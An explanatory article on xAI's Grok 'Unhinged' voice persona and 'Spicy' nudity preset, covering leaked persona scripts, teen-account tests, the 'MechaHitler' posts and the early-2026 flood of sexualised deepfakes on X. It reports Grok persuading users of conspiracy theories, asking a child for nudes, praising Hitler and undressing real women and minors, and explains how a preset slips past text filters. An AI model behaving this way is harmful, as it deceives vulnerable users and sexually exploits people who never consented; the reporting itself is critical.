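# Grok's "Unhinged" and "Spicy" modes: xAI's deliberately edgy settings

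## What the two settings are and why xAI made them

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and that has traded as SpaceX Super Intelligence since October 2026. People use Grok on its own website, in phone apps and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controls. Two of its settings are deliberately edgy. "Unhinged", released in February 2025, is a voice personality that swears at and insults the user. "Spicy", released in August 2025, is an option in Grok's image and video tool that produces nudity and sexual scenes.

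A user reaches Unhinged mode by starting a spoken conversation in the app and picking a personality. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives "therapist", "unhinged" and "sexy" as examples. *Grok and @grok on X*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, lists others, including conspiracy, argumentative and romantic modes and a children's voice mode with a story time and a trivia game. The "unhinged" voice is vulgar, insulting and erratic.

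Spicy mode is one of the ready-made styles a user can choose in Grok Imagine, a tool that makes images from text and turns images into video clips of about six seconds, with sound. It makes the result sexual or nude. Within days of its release, a reporter had used it to generate nude videos of Taylor Swift.

### How a chatbot gets its manner

The language model behind a chatbot has no fixed character, and the company can shape its manner in several ways. Training is the slowest. The model first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing, and the company then adjusts it towards the kind of answer that human raters prefer. xAI (2025) describes the collection in its consumer FAQ as mostly public internet text, from which it removes things it does not want Grok to learn, "such as violent content".

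A much cheaper way to change a chatbot's behaviour is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before the user's words, normally out of the user's sight. Small edits can matter. In July 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded that xAI had instructed Grok not to search X or the web when a question concerned Grok's own identity or preferences. xAI later added the words "even when asked". A system prompt can also describe a character, or persona, for the model to play, and Unhinged is one such persona.

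Filters are separate programs that check a request or a finished answer and block it if it breaks a rule. Training, instructions and filters can all act as safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit harmful output, including age checks and limits on what people may upload. But the same tools can also encourage harmful output, as when a persona calls for the insults that training discouraged.

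### "Woke" AI and "spicy" questions

Musk was objecting to the politics of AI chatbots before he had one of his own. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and left, was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. He said he would build a rival called TruthGPT, "a maximum truth-seeking AI". That July he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and gave HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as his example. In a reply to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he equated training an AI to be "woke" with training it to lie.

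This argument about honesty has some force. A company that trains a model to prefer comfortable answers to true ones is teaching it to deceive, and anyone would consider a deceptive AI a safety problem. But the argument is a reason to build a model that answers contested questions truthfully, not one that swears at people.

When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it sold the candour and the cheek together. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company told readers that it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, that Grok had "a rebellious streak", and that anyone who hated humour should stay away. Grok would also answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line that Fortune (2023) took as mild criticism of competitors. Musk's own summary was that Grok was "based & loves sarcasm", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’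 AI Chatbot Grok*. ("Based" is online slang for independent-minded.)

The launch page is more sober further down. xAI wanted its tools to be useful to "people of all backgrounds and political views" and to empower users "subject to the law". It also promised to work on "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", but made no promise on the page about harms well short of catastrophic, such as harassment and sexual pictures of real people.

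Wired's *Elon Musk Announces Grok, a 'Rebellious' AI With Few Guardrails* (2023) noted that xAI's announcement didn't explain what "spicy" or "rebellious" meant, so early users had to go by examples. Musk posted a screenshot of Grok answering a request for a cocaine recipe, and said that Grok would provide nothing a person couldn't find with an ordinary web search. An X employee shared Grok's reply to someone who wanted a vulgar answer about when to start playing Christmas music ("whenever the hell you want", followed by a suggestion involving a candy cane). An analysis in The Conversation credited Grok's willingness to take spicy questions with helping it go viral, which suggests a commercial motive in addition to the stated one.

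### Fun mode and the long wait for Unhinged

Early users could choose between a "regular" mode and a "fun" mode. Grok described its fun mode as "edgy", while a writer at Vice called it "incredibly cringey". Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge found Grok unfunny. She noticed that it could be aggressive in tone but, unlike a properly funny person, never turned the aggression on the user, which Unhinged mode later did.

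The name goes back to 26 March 2024, when Musk promised an "unhinged fun mode" in addition to the normal and fun modes. He gave no specifics, as iPhone in Canada's *Grok AI Chatbot Coming to X Premium Subscribers This Week* (2024) noted at the time. He teased the mode again in April, but months passed without its release. Meanwhile, he kept promoting Grok as fun. In August 2024, after xAI gave Grok an image generator, *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Musk called Grok the "most fun AI in the world" and that others called it "reckless".

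xAI seems to have dropped fun mode in December 2024. Tech Dev Notes, an account on X that follows changes to the software, reported the removal on 13 December. Yet xAI's help page still listed fun mode in early January 2025, next to regular mode and a new entry for Unhinged, so the page had probably fallen behind the app. The news site TechCrunch spotted the new entry first, according to Talk With Rattan's *Grok AI Could Soon Get an ‘Inappropriate and Offensive’ Unhinged Mode* (2025).

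xAI's wording for that entry survives in MediaPost's *xAI Launches Grok App, Teases 'Unhinged Mode'*. xAI wrote that it intended the mode's answers to be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", in the manner of an amateur stand-up comic "still learning the craft". (MediaPost also reported that free users already had an "Unhinged Fun" mode in December. Since the same article treats Unhinged as still to come, this looks like a mix-up with the old fun mode.)

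Unhinged launched as a voice in February 2025. In January, xAI had stated what it meant the mode to do. By May it had rewritten that description, keeping the amateur comic and the three adjectives but saying that the user "could instruct Grok to be 'unhinged'", which "may result in" answers that are "sometimes" offensive. The change affects who seems responsible for the insults, because the May version presents them as a possible result of the user's request. The January wording is franker, since xAI wrote the persona and added it to the menu.

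### Candour, rudeness and sex

A company can pursue political candour, rude humour or sexual content without the other two, but Musk and xAI have tended to present all three as a single virtue, a chatbot without the usual primness.

People who complained about "woke" AI wanted political candour, and neither mode provides it. Grok's first months showed that a chatbot's tone has little to do with its politics. Soon after X's higher-paying subscribers got Grok in December 2023, they found that, for all its sarcasm, it gave progressive answers on climate change and transgender identity. The researcher David Rozado gave it a political orientation test and placed it on the libertarian left, slightly further from the centre than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action" to move it closer to neutral.

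xAI did adjust Grok's politics, but in the standard version on X rather than in the Unhinged persona. In July 2025 it added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to be "politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism and had defended Musk earlier that year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". xAI removed the line, then restored it about a week later.

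Unhinged mode is for rude humour. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* reported on a clip that circulated in December 2025, in which Musk recommended the mode for parties, saying guests will laugh if you ask Grok for a "vulgar roast" of someone. He made no claim about truth or bias in that pitch, and a mode meant for jokes doesn't need one.

Spicy mode is for sexual content, which xAI was late to allow. When a reporter from The Verge tried the first image generator in August 2024, it produced images of named politicians, celebrities, terrorism and drug use, but refused a request for a naked woman. In December, TechCrunch found that the replacement, xAI's own image model Aurora, would not make nudes either. xAI's least restricted product therefore still barred nudity for about a year, until the company added a preset that allowed it in August 2025. xAI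 named the preset "Spicy", the word it had used in 2023 for questions that other chatbots avoided. That September, Business Insider (2025) listed the "sexy" and "unhinged" voices, a flirtatious avatar that strips on command and the "spicy" setting as signs that xAI had designed Grok to be "deliberately provocative".

### The case for the settings

xAI's main argument is choice. "You direct the interaction with Grok," xAI tells users in the FAQ, and people should be free to use its services as they like if they obey the law, harm nobody and respect its guardrails. The labels help this argument along. A person who picks "unhinged" from a menu has a fair idea of what is coming, and a person who wants a civil assistant can leave it alone. Plenty of human comedy is cruel and filthy, and plenty of adults pay for it. Many also look at pornography, legally, and would rather software did not lecture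 them.

A related argument is that other chatbots refuse too much. If the information is one web search away, as Musk said of Grok's early answers, refusing to give it annoys users without protecting anyone. Grok does refuse less. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that SpeechMap, a project that sends language models sensitive and controversial requests, ranked Grok the most permissive model, with more than 96.2 per cent of requests answered. That is evidence about candour, but it is little evidence about whether anyone is better off for a swearing persona or a nudity preset. Built In also reports that SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, ranked xAI last among AI companies for the maturity of its risk management.

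Refusing less also makes moderation harder. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't draw a hard line at unpleasant material ends up with "a more complex problem with more gray areas". A blanket ban on nudity is crude but easy to apply. Once xAI allows some sexual images, its filters have to distinguish the permitted ones from the illegal ones.

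The argument that users choose the mode themselves works better for Unhinged than for Spicy. The person who receives Unhinged mode's responses is normally the one who asked for them, but a sexual image can show someone who never agreed to it and has never opened the app.

The argument is about adults, but xAI made Grok for "everyone (aged 13 and above)". Under the May 2025 FAQ, users from 13 to 17 needed a parent's permission. On the same page, xAI warned that certain features might involve "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence" and urged parents to monitor their teenagers' use. In SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, the minimum age is still 13 and the warning is nearly identical. The company now also promises safeguards "designed to support age appropriate experiences for minors as required by applicable law".

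### Releases, owners and names

xAI has had one change of owner and two changes of name since it released the two settings. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July. In October President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". A user of X asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI to match, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change."

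- **March 2023:** Musk founds xAI.
- **November 2023:** xAI announces Grok.
- **March 2024:** Musk promises an "unhinged fun mode".
- **August 2024:** Grok gains image generation, using a model from the German company Black Forest Labs.
- **December 2024:** xAI switches to its own image model, Aurora, and drops fun mode.
- **January 2025:** xAI describes Unhinged mode on its help page.
- **February 2025:** xAI releases the Grok 3 model and, in the voice feature, the Unhinged personality.
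- **March 2025:** xAI takes over X Corp., the owner of X.
- **July 2025:** xAI adds animated "companions", one of them a sexualised anime character, and begins releasing Grok Imagine.
- **August 2025:** Spicy mode reaches users of Grok Imagine.
- **December 2025 to January 2026:** Users of X have Grok sexualise photos of women and children. They do it through photo editing on X, a separate feature from Spicy mode.
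- **February 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI.
- **July 2026:** xAI becomes SpaceXAI.
- **October 2026:** SpaceXAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

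## How Unhinged mode works: a scripted character with a voice

As far as anyone outside xAI can tell, Unhinged mode uses the ordinary Grok model rather than a separate, ruder one. The model follows a different script, and a speech system reads its replies aloud.

When a user picks "Unhinged" from the voice menu, Grok puts the persona's system prompt before the conversation. IBTimes UK reports that the menu labels the mode 18+. The model continues the text it receives, so a prompt about a foul-mouthed comedian makes foul-mouthed comedy the likely continuation, whatever the user says next. The speech system reads the answer aloud, with shouting where the character calls for it.

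A leaked script for Ani, another Grok character who is an animated girlfriend, gives some idea of that last step. In the copy on a personal blog, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, xAI tells the model to write numbers as words, keep sentences short enough to say in one breath, and put sound cues in square brackets. The speech system presumably performs the cues instead of reading them out. Unhinged mode's screams may well work similarly.

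As an invented example, suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Default Grok might say seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one. The Unhinged persona might say that it has met houseplants with better survival skills, swear at the user for a sentence or two, and then say seven minutes. The persona changes the tone here but not the facts, though some of xAI's other scripts change the facts too.

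### The first voices

When the voice personalities came out in February 2025, only paying subscribers with the iPhone app could use them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*. On 24 February, the AI researcher Riley Goodside posted the clip that made them famous. In it, he kept interrupting the Unhinged voice and asking it to yell louder. It let out what he called "an inhuman 30-second scream", insulted him and hung up.

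Goodside was provoking the persona, and his clip records a single conversation, but it shows that xAI had set no limit that would stop half a minute of screaming. The persona could also be dull in ordinary use. Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* reported that in tests Grok's voice mode often repeated itself and got stuck in loops, almost as if it were working through prepared talking points.

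OpenAI had found strange behaviour in its own voice mode during testing, including a case in which the model imitated the user's voice. The Decoder notes that OpenAI treated such behaviour as a fault and fixed most of it before the final release. xAI, by contrast, advertised Unhinged mode's shouting. In March 2025 the official Grok account on X described the mode as "designed for wild, uncensored interactions, including shouting and cursing".

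Among the other modes on the menu, Storyteller, Professor and Meditation did roughly what their names suggest. Romantic stammered, Conspiracy often talked about UFOs and Bigfoot, and Sexy, also labelled 18+, behaved like a phone sex line. "Unlicensed Therapist" and "Grok Doc" played a psychologist and a doctor. Users could also write their own characters. At launch, all the ready-made characters shared a single female voice, so they differed mainly in their scripts.

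Users have a longer-running relationship with the animated "companions" that xAI added in July 2025. The first two were Ani and Bad Rudy, a crude red panda who is fond of crime, according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. xAI later added Valentine, a male counterpart to Ani.

### What the scripts said

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for a range of characters.

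The comedian's script is closest to Unhinged mode. In capitals and with swearing, xAI told the model to be unhinged and crazy, come up with "insane ideas", and do "whatever it takes to surprise the human". Its suggestions included masturbation and putting things up one's backside. Mintlify's *Grok Personas*, a documentation page that summarises six of the text personas, describes an "Unhinged Comedian" modelled on "George Carlin, Dave Chappelle, and a feral raccoon on bath salts". It also lists "anti-woke" as part of the character's style, so the persona includes a little of Musk's political complaint. The Unhinged voice's script may not match either of these word for word, but the character is plainly the same.

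In the conspiracy theorist's script, the character spends its time on the message board 4chan, on Infowars videos and in "YouTube conspiracy video rabbit holes". xAI told the model that most people would call it a lunatic, "but you sincerely believe you are correct". It also told the model to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. According to 404 Media, one persona has explicit instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret global cabal runs the world.

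For Ani, xAI wrote a 22-year-old in a "codependent" relationship with the user. She is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", shouts expletives when jealous and expects undivided adoration. The model must be sexually explicit and "initiate most of the time". One line matters more than the capitals. xAI told the model to avoid asking users whether they are comfortable with a topic, because asking "feels unnatural". A character who checks in with the other person is a modest safeguard, and xAI took it out for the sake of realism. (The text comes from a blog, but MediaPost had quoted several of the same phrases from xAI's instructions in July, so the copy is probably genuine.)

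The doctor and therapist scripts have the opposite tone. xAI asked for a "COMMANDING and SMART" voice and "the world's best medical advice", according to MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*. That article treated the exposed personas as prototypes that xAI might never release, but the conspiracy, doctor and therapist voices had been available since February.

xAI had made a point of openness about Grok's main instructions. When users found a line in February 2025 that shielded Musk from criticism, xAI's engineering lead, Igor Babuschkin, said he was "glad we're keeping the prompts open", as Fortune (2025) reported. Users learned about the persona scripts from a news site instead. Most of the personas that Mintlify summarises also have instructions not to use the wording of their script in replies, which keeps the character convincing and the script out of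 view.

### Swearing and persuading

Scripting the model to swear works the same way as scripting it to argue for a false claim, but the risks are different. Someone who hears an insult from Unhinged mode knows it is an insult, and the unpleasantness ends with the call. The conspiracy persona is scripted to convince the listener of something untrue. If it succeeds, the listener still believes the claim after the call and may act on it or repeat it to people who have never opened the app.

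xAI could fairly reply that nobody picks a voice called "Conspiracy" for its accuracy. For most adults it is probably a ham actor with opinions about Bigfoot, and they enjoy it as such. The trouble is the user who isn't joking. A human comedian playing a crank can see that someone in the front row has started to agree, and can drop the act. xAI's script has the model play a sincere believer and keep the conversation going, which is close to the worst way to treat a person with paranoid beliefs.

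When a tester at Common Sense Media described hearing voices, Grok offered a theory about government surveillance through "smart drywall". In another conversation it agreed that friends are "government plants to track your memes", and in a third it answered a question about vaccines with a story involving Saturn and the pineal gland. The testers did not specify the mode for each reply, so some may have come from default Grok. That would be worse for xAI, because the user would not have asked for a conspiracy theorist.

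### Teenagers and the 18+ label

The replies come from Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which also lists Grok's voice modes and is the most thorough test of them with teenage accounts. The testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 in the iPhone app, on the website and through the @grok account on X. They used free and paid plans, gave both true and false ages in the app, and switched Kids Mode on and off. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions that most teenagers wouldn't know.

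The website did not ask users' ages and opened all of Grok's features to everyone, including the Sexy and Conspiracy modes and the adult companions. The app asked for an age but did not verify the answer. Teenagers who told the truth got only default chat, a story voice, a trivia voice and one companion, a milder red panda called Good Rudi, but they could get everything by lying. Grok also did not change its behaviour when users talked about teachers or high school.

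Grok's results for teenagers who gave their real age are harder to excuse than an age check that a child can defeat by lying, which is a common failing on the internet. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit sexual content. With Kids Mode on and the age set to 14, Grok offered "regret sex" as a way of framing sexual assault, and told a joke about fat people on request. One likely reason for Good Rudi's drift is that its script makes up less of the text as a conversation grows, and so has less influence on later replies. But a character that starts speaking in another character's voice also suggests a software fault.

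The review gives examples but no rates, so parents can't learn from it how often any of this happens. It also reports no separate results for Unhinged. Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said in its press release that all chatbots have risks but that Grok was "among the worst we've seen". Education Week (2026) asked X to respond to the findings and got no answer.

### A persona in the back seat

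Tesla began adding Grok to its cars in July 2025. According to BroBible's *‘WARNING Parents’*, drivers needed no Grok account and could choose among personalities from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged". Families share cars, and without an account, users may never see the app's question about age.

That October, Farah Nasser, a former journalist in Toronto, told CBC News that her 12-year-old son had been talking to the family's Tesla about football when Grok asked him, "Why don't you send me some nudes?" MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) adds that the adult content setting and Kids Mode were both off. The boy had switched to a personality named Gork, which the menu described only as a "lazy male", according to AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*. Nasser said that a label such as "R-rated" would have kept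 him from pressing the button.

The story rests on one family's account. If it is accurate, it undercuts xAI's argument that users choose what they get. The name "Unhinged" gives fair warning, but "Lazy male" sounds like a choice of voice, and a parent who saw it would have had no reason to object.

Joke labels can also mislead. An adult who gets the joke in "Unlicensed Therapist" won't mistake the voice for treatment. But in the text version, which xAI called "Not a Therapist", the script describes the model as a "compassionate, empathetic, and professional AI therapist". The user reads the disclaimer once, on the menu, and then talks to a character written to act like a professional therapist. Common Sense Media's results suggest what that can lead to, though these too may come from other modes. When a tester with a 14-year-old's account mentioned tiredness and trouble concentrating, Grok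 brought up ADHD, mania and anxiety. When testers said they didn't want to talk to an adult about their mental health, Grok supported that choice.

### MechaHitler, which nobody selected

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts from its ordinary X account, not through a selectable persona. This was the worst thing it said that year, and the people reading had not picked a character or passed an 18+ label.

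The cause was still a few lines of instructions. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it. PolitiFact reported that xAI changed the system prompt over the same weekend. The best-known new line is milder in full than its reputation suggests. It instructed Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

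Another instruction, to "follow the tone and context" of the user, may have done more damage. Willison (2025) reproduced a later explanation from the @grok account, which said this instruction had led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

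This is relevant to the personas, although none of them was involved. xAI wrote a line about tone, probably just to make replies livelier, and Grok ended up praising Hitler. The persona scripts push the model much harder, in capitals, towards insanity, jealousy or false belief. xAI has to rely on the model's training and filters to withstand instructions that xAI wrote to make the model less restrained.

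The newer Grok 4 later searched the web for facts about itself, found the MechaHitler posts and began using the name again. xAI added the instruction against such searches, described earlier, to fix what Willison calls "the Hitler surname problem".

SpaceX named "Unhinged" Voice Mode as a current business risk when it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*, and there is no sign that the company has withdrawn the mode since. SpaceXSI has updated the underlying technology, announcing a new speech model on 14 October in *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). The company said there that Grok Voice handles millions of conversations a day across Tesla and SpaceX.

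## How Spicy mode works and what it produced

Spicy mode is one of four presets for animating pictures in Grok Imagine, alongside Custom, Normal and Fun. The user types a description, chooses one of the still pictures the app makes from it, and selects a preset. The video follows about 15 seconds later. The Independent described the tool as one for paying users when it appeared in early August 2025, but xAI opened it to everyone on 7 August.

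Mati Roy, an xAI employee, had written in a now-deleted post on X that Grok Imagine videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity", referring to the fourth preset. With most image generators, a user who wants nudity has to ask for it in words, which a filter can check. In Spicy mode, the preset supplies the sexual part, so the user's request can be entirely innocent.

### Taylor Swift and the lookalike problem

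Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, tried the tool on 5 August. She asked for pictures of Taylor Swift at a music festival and got more than 30, many of them in revealing clothes, according to Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025). She picked one and pressed Spicy, and on this first attempt the video showed Swift topless, though Weatherbed had not asked for nudity.

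xAI's acceptable use policy bans "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". A user could therefore break the company's rule by choosing an option from the company's own menu.

One reporter's test can't show how often this happened. xAI had some limits on pictures of real people, and early users found nudity slightly tricky to get, as PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) noted. Grok Imagine refused TechCrunch's request for a picture of a pregnant President Trump, for example, but the limits did not prevent a topless video of a singer.

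Fifteen consumer, privacy and child safety groups ran a more careful test on 11 August. They described it three days later in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter to American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. The app did not offer Spicy for real photos that the testers uploaded, but it did for pictures Grok had generated, and it turned these into nude videos. Users could make the generated pictures look like specific real people.

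The limit on uploads stopped people from using a photo of a classmate or colleague. It protected celebrities much less, because the model could produce their faces from a name alone. The groups also worried about how easily xAI could drop the limit, calling its removal "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment".

They considered the age check weak. On phones, a box asked for the user's year of birth with 2000 already filled in, so a child could get through without changing it. The website showed two buttons and highlighted the one for adults.

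### Did xAI open Spicy to uploaded photos?

xAI probably lifted the August limit for a while. In late October 2025, PiunikaWeb's *Grok users say its no longer generating NSFW videos from uploaded images* (2025) collected complaints from people who had been making explicit videos from images they uploaded. One user said that almost any request worked until 15 October, some still worked until 27 October, and after that even requests for cartoon breasts failed. If so, xAI lifted the limit within about two months and then brought in a stricter one.

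The only evidence is user reports, which xAI had not confirmed. The reports do not show how many of the uploads were photos of real people rather than drawings or AI-made pictures. Some users may also have typed their own instructions instead of pressing Spicy.

Users complained that they could upload an innocent photo of two people sitting together and ask for a normal video, only for Grok to make the pair start kissing and moderation to block the result. If so, the model still tended towards sexual scenes, and xAI was relying on a filter to catch them afterwards.

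### What xAI's rules allowed

xAI publishes some of Grok's safety instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined them in January 2026, about two months after xAI had last updated them. The rule with "the highest priority" forbids Grok to help anyone who clearly intends to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. The same instructions place "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content. They also tell Grok to "assume good intent", and they add that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage".

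There is a case for that last line. Adults call each other girls all the time, and a filter that refused every request containing the word would be useless. But the two possible mistakes are far from equal when the product makes sexual pictures. A wrong refusal costs an adult user one image, while a wrong acceptance may create sexual imagery of a child. xAI told the model to resolve doubt in the user's favour. (xAI wrote these instructions for the chatbot, so it is unclear how far they governed the Spicy preset.)

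Under a narrower rule Musk has given for nudity, Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", roughly what an R-rated film might show, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The word "imaginary" is unclear here, because the topless scene of Swift in Weatherbed's video was never filmed, but the video is still a deepfake, a realistic AI-made image of a real person doing something she did not do.

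### Photo editing on X

Most of the images behind the scandal of early 2026 came from photo editing on X, which did not require anyone to choose Spicy. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), give the timeline. In March 2025, xAI let X users ask the @grok account to generate pictures, and about a month later it let them ask for edits to pictures that people had posted. Complaints about edits that undressed women began in May. In July, xAI moved the account to the Grok Imagine model, which was better at preserving the face in the original photo.

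On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The @grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in The New York Times.

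Users have also been able to make images in the standalone Grok app and on its website since December 2024, and both later gained Spicy mode. What users make there stays private unless they share a link, whereas the @grok account replied in public, often under the victim's own post.

Officials and journalists often treated these three routes as one. "This is not spicy. This is illegal," a European Commission spokesman said of Spicy mode at the height of the scandal, and DW attributed the requests to undress people in photos to Spicy mode as well. The confusion is understandable because the same image model served all three. But the large counts that follow cover only what the @grok account posted on X, so they provide almost no information about how much Spicy mode produced.

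### Counting the images

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, collected the first big sample. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) gathered 20,000 images that @grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content, and used one of Google's Gemini models to sort them. In 53 per cent, someone was wearing very little, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Only 6 per cent of the 20,000 showed public figures, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

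The best-known figure is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that Musk had sued, unsuccessfully so far, over earlier research on X. The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images the account posted between 29 December and 8 January and, with the help of an AI tool, classed 12,995 (65 per cent) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation, which applies that percentage to all the images to reach an estimate of 3,002,712.

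Conger and her colleagues got a lower number by a different method. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexualised images of women.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, watched the account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

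CCDH's total averages about 11,400 images an hour over 11 days, 1.7 times Oh's rate. To understand the gap, it helps to compare the total number of images behind each estimate and the share that the researchers called sexualised.

| Count | Dates | All images per hour | Share sexualised | Sexualised images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 17,500 | 65% | 11,400 |
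| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 20,400 | 41% (women only) | 8,300 |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | 7,900 | 85% | 6,700 |

Oh put a larger share of images in the sexualised category than CCDH did, so a stricter definition can't explain her lower figure. The dates don't explain much either, because CCDH's period includes two quieter days before Musk's bikini post, which should have lowered its average. The counts differ most in the total number of images. Oh's figures imply that she saw about 7,900 an hour, less than half the rate in the other two counts. 5 January could have been a slow day, but that seems unlikely in a week when X was reporting record engagement. More likely, her method caught only part of the output, so her figure is probably too low.

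CCDH's estimate is better as a total, but it uses a broad definition of a sexualised image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the definition covers realistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear "or similarly revealing clothing", or with sexual fluids. That would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. CCDH also didn't look at the requests, so it could not distinguish altered photos of real people from images of people Grok had invented. Three million is a reasonable estimate of the number of sexualised images, but it would be a guess to say that all of them showed people who had not consented.

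Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, tried to count only non-consensual images and got a far lower figure. It found roughly one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and the surge was only beginning that day.

CCDH's figure for children is less certain than its overall total because it is based on far fewer images. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which CCDH scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, mostly from before the surge. Even at that lower rate, there would have been about 7,000 such images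 over the 11 days CCDH studied. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the 101 images CCDH identified were still accessible on X.

The Star reported that one of the women affected, a 23-year-old student named Maddie, woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had used Grok to remove her boyfriend and most of her clothes from a photo of the couple in a bar. She and her friends reported the images and heard nothing. When she reported another post by one of the men, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

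### The app and the website

Nobody has published a comparable count for the standalone service, which offers Spicy mode. xAI told Canada's privacy commissioner that it had no reliable way to work out how many harmful deepfakes the service had produced.

Outsiders have learned what Grok produces from links that users created. In January 2026 Wired reported that AI Forensics had reviewed about 800 images and videos recovered from Grok's website, and that almost a tenth were photorealistic and appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* explains that this material had turned up in Google's index. The sample contains only what users had shared and Google had found, so the proportion can't be applied to everything Grok makes. But the findings do mean that xAI's safeguards had failed dozens of times on the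 category its rules prioritized above all others.

AI Forensics later went through two thousand conversations with Grok. It reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that nearly all of the content it analysed showed nudity or sex, and that it had passed images of suspected minors to the French authorities. The group found this material much more explicit than what @grok was posting on X. More images appeared on X, where they humiliated people publicly, but the worst documented images came from Grok's website. Researchers could not tell whether users had made these with the Spicy preset or with their own written instructions.

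### Restrictions and retests

On 28 December the @grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. X and xAI say they began investigating that day. In its first official response, on 3 January, X threatened users who made illegal images but announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported.

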